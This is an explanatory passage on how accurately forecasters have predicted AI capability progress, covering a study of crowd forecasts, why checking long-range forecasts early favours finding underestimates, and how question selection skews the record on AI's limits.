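EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms, in which events mostly happened as often as crowds of forecasters had predicted, though their forecasts were systematically biased in some important areas. The record on AI capabilities consists of only a few dozen questions, many of them about the same handful of benchmarks. Based on that record, forecasters probably tend to expect slower progress than actually occurs, but there are too few questions to measure how large the bias is.

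Part of that lean toward underestimates comes from when people check the forecasts. A forecast of 33% by 2030 can prove too low at any time, as LEAP's coding forecast did, but it can't prove too high until 2030. Any errors found in LEAP's long-range forecasts by 2026 must therefore be underestimates. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are better evidence because their deadlines had passed, so their forecasts could have proved either too high or too low.

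Question writers also need outcomes they can score, so they ask about tests, competitions and proofs, which are tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI has advanced most where feedback is fast and right answers are clear, and that finding a cure for cancer will go more slowly because experiments on living things take years. If so, forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics may be about right on medicine, or may even expect progress there too soon. Success at proofs is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't reason its way to anything new, but weak evidence against the claim that it won't be able to run a clinical trial or manage an office.

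The tournament also didn't ask about feats that everyone thought were hopeless for AI, because organisers prefer questions on which people disagree. If it had asked in 2022 whether AI would be running a hospital without staff by 2025, participants would have put the probability at almost zero and been right. Leaving out easy, correct claims about what AI can't do makes the share of such claims that fail look higher than it is.

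Most of the questions had a date, but the strongest claims about limits are that AI will never do something. Forecasting a date three years too late for the Olympiad result doesn't refute a belief that progress will stop somewhere further on, and the scores don't show where that might be. Some of the longer-range questions from 2022 will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.
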